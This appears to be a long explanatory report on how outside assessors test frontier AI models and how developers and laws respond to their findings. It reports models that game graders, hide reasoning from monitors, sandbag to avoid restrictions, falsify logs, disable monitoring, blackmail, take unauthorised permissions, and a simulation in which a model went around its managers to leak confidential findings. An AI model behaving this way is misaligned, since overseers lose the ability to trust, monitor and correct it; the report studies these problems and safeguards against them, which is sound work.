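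Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the model again sided with the grader more as training went on. To check the method, they trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Another version that had learned to cheat on tests moved towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

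The o3 checkpoints came from a stage without safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to the product customers used. The experiments also covered only coding, where training pressure is especially strong. They still show that ordinary training for ability can produce this tendency without anyone intending it. A developer could easily influence an AI assessor with the same tendency, since the assessor would look for the verdict its training had rewarded.

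#### Punishing what the model writes down

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is possible because current models can't hold long sequences of reasoning internally and have to write them out, and because they often think aloud even when they don't need to. The paper adds that in the training that produces reasoning models, developers usually score only the final answer, so the model gains little by making its reasoning look harmless.

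Penalising a model for bad thoughts can remove warning signs from its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI, who penalised a coding model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this pressure made the model behave better, but with too much it kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions.

Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. If people rate answers while looking at the reasoning, or if the same parts of the model produce both, training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6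 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had changed how the models reasoned.

On one test of secretly completing a side task, Mythos Preview's success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither result shows that the error caused these changes, since more capable models may be better at keeping secrets.

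Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) did this in several settings by rewarding models for reasoning that helps an observer predict what they will do. The paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade the monitor. Korbak and colleagues also caution against an absolute ban on training the chain of thought. They think a developer could reasonably choose such training if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

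#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell whether safety training has worked. In Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail and similar behaviour, a model misbehaved more when its output described the situation as real than when it described it as a test. Anthropic's researchers later suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of blackmail in the same scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, which means the original 0% was partly due to the model's ability to recognise a test.

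Newer models more often state a suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic reported significantly more of these statements from Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. For Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish the full results of one set of scenarios because the model so clearly recognised them, according to a system card passage quoted in Willison (2025). This reason was sound, since the results might have been misleadingly good.

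OpenAI traced the rise in o3's mentions of being tested to capability training, which included no safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might score or supervise the task. The paper compares a late checkpoint from before o3's safety training with the released model.

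In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. The late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of cases and the released model in 0.7%. Reasoning about graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about graders and oversight.

Another test checked whether the model would deliberately score badly to avoid restrictions. Misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a third test, which used an impossible programming task, reasoning about oversight barely changed. Højmark and colleagues add that in earlier anti-scheming experiments, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

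### Evidence of a real repair

Training may also fix some problems rather than only hide them. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released model schemed half as often when its instructions gave it no particular goal, but there was no significant change when they strongly pushed it to pursue one. The most natural reading is that training partly fixed the problem, which an average of the two results would have concealed.

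Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview gives the best public description of how a developer can try to fix the cause of misbehaviour. During early internal use, the model sometimes took permissions it didn't have or destroyed things that got in its way. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this and gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model couldn't gain by misbehaving more discreetly. Anthropic made the tasks unlike both its tests and the settings where the trouble had occurred, so an improvement in those settings would be evidence that the training had carried over.

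Anthropic took several months to address blackmail by models in the same way, using training material very different from the test. It has deliberately left some other behaviour alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied the causes enough for a principled fix.

This approach depends on held-out tests, which the developer never trains on or uses to choose between training methods. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, Anthropic staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to compare possible repairs. They take the training data for the repair from a different source and reserve the audits and monitoring for the final check.

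In the example above, suppose a held-out test catches 80% of faulty models, including those that have learned to pass the first test. It would catch about 10 of the 12, leaving about 2 faulty models among the 90 that pass both tests, which is better than the original 4.8%. But if the developer retrains the 10 failures until they pass, the second test loses its value in the same way as the first.

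Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes acts on findings from its reserved audits and monitors, so they influence training indirectly, but it considers the risk of overfitting low. The company has explained its reasons in more detail than most, but it still decides whether a test has stayed separate enough from training. An outside organisation could hold the final test, run it once on the model intended for release and report how many earlier versions had taken it. Apollo Research goes further and wants outsiders to examine the training run itself, including how the developer responded to warning signs.

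### The simulation in which Claude went around its managers

Lynch and colleagues also tested what a model would do if its managers rejected a valid finding. Anthropic published this simulation in July 2026. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.5 assisted a fictional safety team at Anthropic under the name Atlas. Its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". Its record of past work showed that raising concerns internally had succeeded before.

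Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. The fictional company was about to announce that a new model, Claude 5, could resist such an attack with 150 examples. Atlas found a folder with an older result in which the same model had failed at 15 examples under the standard method.

Atlas raised this with the head of evaluations, Misha, and refused a request to move the older results to a private archive. It then went to the team leader and the company's leadership, and was told that the leadership had seen the files and was confident in the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) found from the transcripts that the person who overruled Atlas was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's 14,000-word post hadn't mentioned this.

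At first Atlas accepted the decision. Then the model launched, Misha resigned and the folder disappeared. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a channel shared with other AI companies but couldn't post there.

Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had already approached it with her own worries. It gave her a link to Misha's files, explained how someone could raise the matter externally, and offered her everything it had. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. When she decided to post a question in the shared channel, Atlas helped her make it sound like an ordinary query about methods. Researchers at other companies then asked Anthropic to repeat the test.

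An AI model played all the human characters, following a script that forbade them to suggest outside disclosure. The researchers still made the situation tempting by including a visible audit team and signs of a cover-up. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people can design such scenarios to reach a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to portray AI as dangerous.

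The behaviour was also rare in its most direct form. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In 9 of the 260 runs, including 3 with Opus 4.7, the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. That count excludes coaching a person to do it, which the researchers could not reliably score automatically. The simulation therefore shows that a model can behave like this, but it is weak evidence of how often one would in a real office.

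### Assessors that defer and assessors that don't

If Atlas had stopped when the leadership told it to, the misleading claim would have stood. If an assessor always defers, a developer can silence it with a single email, so it offers little protection against the managers who most need checking.

An assessor that overrides its managers creates a different danger. Atlas happened to be right, but it had only part of the evidence, and another model might be just as confident and still be wrong. Lynch called the episode "clearly an example of AI out of control", even though Atlas's motives seemed ethical, and asked who is accountable for a leak that nobody told the model to make.

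If an AI assessor leaked every case it flagged as a cover-up, its mistaken leaks could easily outnumber its justified ones. Suppose it handles 1,000 disputed findings a year, and managers are hiding something in 10 of them. It correctly flags 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, which is about 20. About 20 of its 29 leaks would then expose confidential information for no good reason. A human whistleblower usually acts once and suffers personally for it, while thousands of copies of a model could repeat the same error.

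Without leaking anything, Atlas could refuse to move the files, keep its objection on record and decline to help with the announcement. Anthropic's written principles for Claude favour raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action. Lynch and colleagues regard Atlas's internal escalation and refusal as reasonable, but object to what it did afterwards. However, refusing protects the public only if somebody who doesn't answer to the same managers hears about it.

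### Safeguards for AI assessors

Using judges from several developers helps counter judges' bias towards their own model family, and it would have exposed many of the false labels in the Lynch experiment. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows that researchers can estimate and correct family bias in a mixed panel without knowing the right score for every answer. But models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, and the paper cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. A majority vote could also overrule the only judge that noticed a problem, so a person should review serious disagreements.

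A developer may not want to send its internal transcripts to a competitor's model. It could run an openly available model on its own computers instead, though that model might miss things a stronger one would catch.

Outside control of the judge's instructions addresses a bigger weakness, which is that whoever writes the prompt has a lot of influence over the result. One sentence about consequences changed Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 16.7%. An outside assessor could write the questions and definitions, fix the version of the judge, and add some transcripts with known answers to check it. The judge should always be able to decline, and the developer should have to report how often it did. The developer would still control how the judge was trained, which is another reason to include models it didn't build.

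A tamper-evident log would make it harder to discard an unwelcome finding. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The developer could still rewrite the whole log, so an outsider needs to receive the latest code regularly. The log can't reveal a test that nobody recorded or a transcript that never reached the assessor. Numbering every agent session when it starts would help, because an outsider could then ask why the assessor saw every session except 4,001 to 4,200.

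A fixed reporting channel deals most directly with the dilemma Atlas faced. The developer would agree in advance which findings go to named people outside management, such as a board committee or an outside assessor. The AI assessor would automatically send those people its finding and the managers' reply, and would have no permission to contact anyone else. It wouldn't have to decide whether its managers were corrupt or recruit a nervous colleague. In the example with 1,000 disputes, the 20 false alarms would give the recipients some extra reading instead of causing 20 leaks.

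The channel would work only if managers couldn't secretly raise the threshold for a report. The developer also runs the computers that send the messages, and could block them as easily as the simulated company blocked Atlas's email. A daily message, sent even when there is nothing to report, would let the recipients notice within a day that the messages had stopped.

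## What developers do after an unwelcome finding

A reporting channel that managers can't block gets an unwelcome finding to people outside management, but the developer still decides what happens to the model. In the earlier example of the coding agent that switched off its monitoring in six of 400 runs, the developer has five main options.

| Response | In the example | Evidence that the finding caused it |
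|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay | Postpone the release or take the agent out of internal use | The developer names the finding and says what must change before it resumes |
| Repair and retest | Retrain the model and let the assessor try new tasks | The change targets this fault, and results from before and after are public |
| Release with added safeguards | Add a second monitor that the agent can't reach | The earlier release plan had no second monitor |
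| Dispute the finding | Argue that a crashed server caused the shutdowns | The reply addresses the assessor's evidence and the assessor can check it |
| Proceed unchanged | Release on the planned day | There is no change to explain, but records can show whether managers had read the finding |

Developers can combine these responses. After AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI repaired its filters and released the model, but AISI couldn't properly retest the repaired filters. Delay isn't always the best choice, since the developer may be able to release the agent on time if a second monitor reliably catches every shutdown.

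Developers have fewer options when a finding arrives after release. On 8 May, METR published its objection to Anthropic's February argument on automated research. The model was already in public use, so Anthropic could improve the argument or withdraw the model, but it could no longer delay the release.

Developers often change their safeguards, so a change that follows a finding may have nothing to do with it. Suppose a developer updates its monitoring at random times, once every two months on average, for reasons unrelated to its assessors' findings. The chance of at least one update in the 60 days after any given finding is about 63%, and it would be wrong to credit the assessor with any of those updates.

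A developer's statement helps show whether a finding changed its plans, but the developer may credit a respected assessor for work that was already under way, or leave out a finding to avoid admitting a fault. A plan dated before the finding is better evidence. If the plan of 1 June has one monitor, the assessor reports the shutdowns on 10 June, and the plan of 20 June has two monitors, the finding is the most likely reason for the change.

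### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026, measures how often companies publicly respond to outside findings. The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

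They classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that a test of an identifiable model or developer had revealed a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. They also set criteria in advance for what counted as a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

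The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 154 findings behind the 86% figure could include some that companies fixed or had good reason to reject. A company that fixed a jailbreak but announced only "improved safeguards" would count as not responding, because it didn't name the finding. So would a company that rejected a finding for good reasons, because only a mitigation counts as a response. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems without saying so, the share without a fix would be 43%.

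The count could also make companies look better than they are. It starts from published findings, so it leaves out any that a developer vetoed. A documented response also may not work, since a company can truthfully announce a new filter that stops very little. Brundage and colleagues warned in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that applies to the other 25 findings too.

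The study is therefore good evidence that the public can seldom tell whether a finding led to a fix, but much weaker evidence of how many fixes were made. Casper and colleagues compared AI assessors with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes could make companies respond more consistently.

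### OpenAI's monitoring

Even when an assessor and a developer cooperate closely, it can be hard to tell what a finding changed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research ran the test from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's code and documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They then gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

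METR's account, published on 22 October, reported several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and disclosed that the company hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. The same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI said it now monitored all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI also said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR hadn't evaluated that claim.

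OpenAI's monitoring changed and the findings were published, but the order of events doesn't show whether one caused the other. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring during the test, and the testers didn't evaluate those changes. Their report may have led OpenAI to extend its coverage, or it may only have sped up an existing plan. The prospect of publication may also have contributed to the changes, since OpenAI had ten weeks between the end of the test and the day outsiders would read about the gaps. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing when it planned and made each change.

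### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, concerned the pace of the company's whole research effort, so it was harder to act on than a finding about a faulty monitor, which a developer can patch within weeks.

Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and other records between 12 August and 29 October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

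AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic to be developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower. As Brinsa explains, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

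The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the benchmarks. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other developers.

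METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried many more ideas because AI had made experiments quick to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

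METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from July's models was low, but it was less reassuring about the following year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

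#### Whether the finding crossed a threshold

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for automated research. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra reads the policy's baseline for a doubling as the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

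The baseline is open to dispute because METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. For example, if the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in that period, by 12 in the fastest sustained stretch, and by 20 now, the current rate would be twice the average but only 1.67 times the fastest earlier rate. Outsiders can't settle the question themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

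Anthropic accepted much of the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own, and that AI was speeding up research, though exactly how much was hard to say. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its August report had been more reassuring. METR's questions could explain the change of tone, but so could new internal data, or lawyers who wanted to warn investors about every serious risk.

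#### Calls for regulation

The assessment had clearer effects outside Anthropic. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested, so that legislators could read the full report.

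Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

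### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, less than four weeks after METR's report, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

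*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The training delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

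The delay is evidence that a company can accept a commercial cost less than two weeks after listing its shares. It is weaker evidence that an assessment can make a company do so, because Amodei named no finding as the cause. METR's report may have contributed, but Amodei had already called for slower development in September. Someone at Anthropic presumably compared its protections with the higher standard and found them lacking. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Publishing the comparison would let outsiders judge in January whether the company had resumed training because it met the standard or because six weeks had passed.

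Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the technology's safety properties. But outsiders can't rely on a company to make the same choice again. After an earlier temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

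The 14-day wait could be the most useful measure for assessors, because it gives them time to test a model before it helps build the next one. But METR and Redwood spent longer than that testing OpenAI's monitors. Unless an assessor's finding can extend the wait, Anthropic can start using the model after 14 days, whatever the tests show.

The training delay may also do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or at most half a day for each week of delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors can keep working.

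Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing what Anthropic gives up, while the forecasters were estimating what the world gains, so both judgements can be right. Better security for the weights would also be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

### What should follow from a finding

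*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and feed into decisions. A developer with no rule for how results affect its decisions can wait to see a result before deciding how much it matters. By then the launch date is close and the consequences of a delay are clear, so staff have a strong reason to treat the finding as an exception. Because the launch is already scheduled, the developer can go ahead without overruling anyone or breaking a promise.

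*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects more broadly to this default, under which developers may continue until an outsider proves that a particular system is dangerous. It argues that developers should have to prove that the system is safe, and quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations aren't comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The essay is too harsh on assessors, whose findings, such as AISI's jailbreak, have led to repairs. But it is right that a failure to find danger shouldn't count as permission to proceed.

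Four rules would give a finding increasing force.

| Rule | What the developer must do to proceed | Main weakness | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | It can ignore the finding without saying so | Almost none |
| Written reply | Answer the finding by a deadline | It can give a vague answer | Some staff time |
| Board vote | Persuade a majority of directors | Directors may depend on management for information and share its incentives | Usually a few days' delay |
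| Automatic pause | Show that its safeguards are adequate | It has more reason to avoid tests or choose lenient assessors | Possibly weeks of lost sales and delayed benefits |

Advice works if managers already want to know about problems. It does little to restrain managers who don't.

Developers would find it harder to quietly ignore a significant finding if they had to reply to it in writing. The developer would say whether it accepts the evidence, what it will change and by when, and how the assessor can check the change. If it disagrees, it could explain why. Such replies would have answered many of the questions that the Belfer Center's researchers couldn't settle from public documents. A developer could still just write "we take this seriously and continue to improve our safeguards", so the assessor should be able to publish a judgement that the reply doesn't address the finding.

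A board vote makes named people responsible for accepting a risk. The vote would have to come before the release, and the assessor should present the finding to the board in person. But directors of a listed company also have to consider its shareholders, so a vote is a better safeguard against a reckless manager than against recklessness by the company as a whole.

An automatic pause shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In the example, the rule might require the developer to stop using the agent unsupervised if it disables its monitoring even once. The developer could resume unsupervised use once an outside assessor confirms, on new tasks, that a separate monitor catches the behaviour. The parties would have to agree on the trigger and the test for resuming before training begins. Otherwise the developer could revise them later, as it can its safety framework. Someone other than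 the developer would also have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

An automatic pause gives the developer more to lose from an honest finding, and so more reason to prefer a lenient assessor or to avoid testing at all. The pause therefore needs an assessor that the developer didn't choose, and it should also apply if the developer skips a required test.

### False alarms

Suppose assessors test 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Their test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it flags 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. If developers paused every flagged model, only about a third of the pauses would be for dangerous models.

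If each pause costs the developer $400 million, the 28 pauses cost $11.2 billion. If they prevent all the harm from the 9 dangerous models, they are worthwhile when that harm would average more than about $1.24 billion per model, which is only slightly above SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. But a developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would find the pauses worthwhile only if the average harm exceeded $12.4 billion per model. A developer left to decide alone will therefore pause too rarely, even if it calculates honestly.

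These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. A delay holds up useful work, such as finding software flaws before criminals do. And if managers see two false alarms for every real one, they may start to treat all alarms as false.

A second test can reduce the number of unnecessary long pauses. The developer could hold the model for a few days while another team tries new tasks, and start the longer pause only if that team also finds the problem. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it would flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 2 of the 19 safe ones. Most of the long pauses would then be justified, though the developer would miss about one more dangerous model. The developer can also limit the pause to the activity that the finding concerns. A finding about biological weapons is a reason to restrict answers about biology but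 may not be a reason to stop work on a coding agent.

### Competitors that continue

If one developer leads another by three months, a six-week pause uses up nearly half of that lead. The rival may then release an equally dangerous model first, and the careful developer would lose sales without making the public much safer. A proposal summarised by Fudan University would therefore have frontier laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to effective verification.

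A national law could at least keep one domestic developer from gaining when another pauses. In the 30 November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded assessors, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. But a national law wouldn't slow developers in other countries, and Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

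Competition is a much weaker reason to ignore a finding about danger inside the company. An agent that switches off its own monitoring is just as dangerous to run when a rival is running one too. Competition also does not justify refusing to reply in writing or hold a board vote, since a developer could usually do either within days while other work continues.

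## Legal and voluntary duties to disclose findings

California and the European Union now require frontier developers to disclose some of what they know about severe risks, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. But most of the legal duties start when there is an accident or a product launch, so a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model may not have to tell anyone promptly.

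### Three laws compared

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate repeats much of California's wording but gives developers less time to report an incident. The final version omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law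 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

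| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
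| What they must assess | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The same | Systemic risk, using evaluations and adversarial tests |
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a summary of assessments with each new model | The same | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What an authority gets | Incident reports and regular summaries of internal-use assessments | The same | Under the Code, the full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents |
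| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | "Without undue delay", which the Code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
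| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | The same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Outside review | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | The same | The Code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

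A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it misses developers that build equally capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition.

Neither state law sets a standard for the tests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risks, if it has one. A company could probably comply by publishing an honest description of a weak procedure. A New York bill introduced by Senator Gounardes would require regulators to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, according to its text on the State Senate's website.

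Both state laws give some legal force to a large developer's own promises, because it can be fined for breaking its safety framework. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises 400 test runs before every release risks a fine if it stops at 300, but it would risk very little by promising only "appropriate testing".

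The ban on misleading statements is more useful when a developer rewords a finding. If a developer knew that its model had deliberately switched off monitoring and publicly described this as "occasional interruptions in logging", California's Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of the test result.

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, while the EU's maximum is about eleven days'. New York has the better idea of charging large developers for the running costs of the office that administers its law, a modest version of the compulsory levy that some researchers want to fund outside assessors.

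#### Federal law

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Secrecy terms in a defence contract might therefore override some of its duties. Both states can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead.

No such federal statute existed by the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (30 September) reported that President Donald Trump still opposed federal legislation, that Congress was at an impasse and that states were continuing to pass AI laws despite Congress's earlier attempts to pre-empt them. An executive order had created a process for national security agencies to review the models most capable of cyberattacks before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day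 Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can decline to take part, and the government can't use the review to block a launch.

### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose the developer's own staff discover the coding agent's six shutdowns in 400 test runs. The company hasn't released the agent, and no harm has occurred.

Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This exception doesn't cover behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so the developer doesn't have to file an incident report if a model disables its monitoring in a test that staff built to see whether it would.

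If they were testing only how well the agent writes code and noticed the shutdowns by chance, that exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The developer would then have to judge whether the agent had been deceptive and whether the shutdowns materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could plausibly answer no to either question.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. If the company already uses the agent internally, the shutdowns should affect that assessment. But a finding made the day after one summary might not be reported until the next one, three months later, and the developer decides how much detail to include.

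The public wouldn't see this summary, because the law exempts it from public records requests. If the company releases the agent, its transparency report must summarise the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If the company first retrains the agent and finds no failures in a new test, SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the report must mention the earlier checkpoint's six failures.

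New York's law will work in almost the same way. A developer there will need the office's agreement to replace the three-month schedule. If the shutdowns counted as an incident, the 72 hours would start when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, so the developer couldn't gain time by delaying a formal decision.

In the EU, a serious incident generally requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so this finding wouldn't qualify. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, but the Commission learns from this only that the model exists. The AI Office would normally receive the test results in the model report, which signatories of the Code submit by the time they put the model on the European market. A company that keeps the model for internal use might never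 submit that report. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A coding agent that helps build the company's main product may not qualify.

| Rules | Who must learn of the finding | When | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, if the finding is part of an internal-use assessment | Usually within three months | Perhaps in a summary, if the company releases the model |
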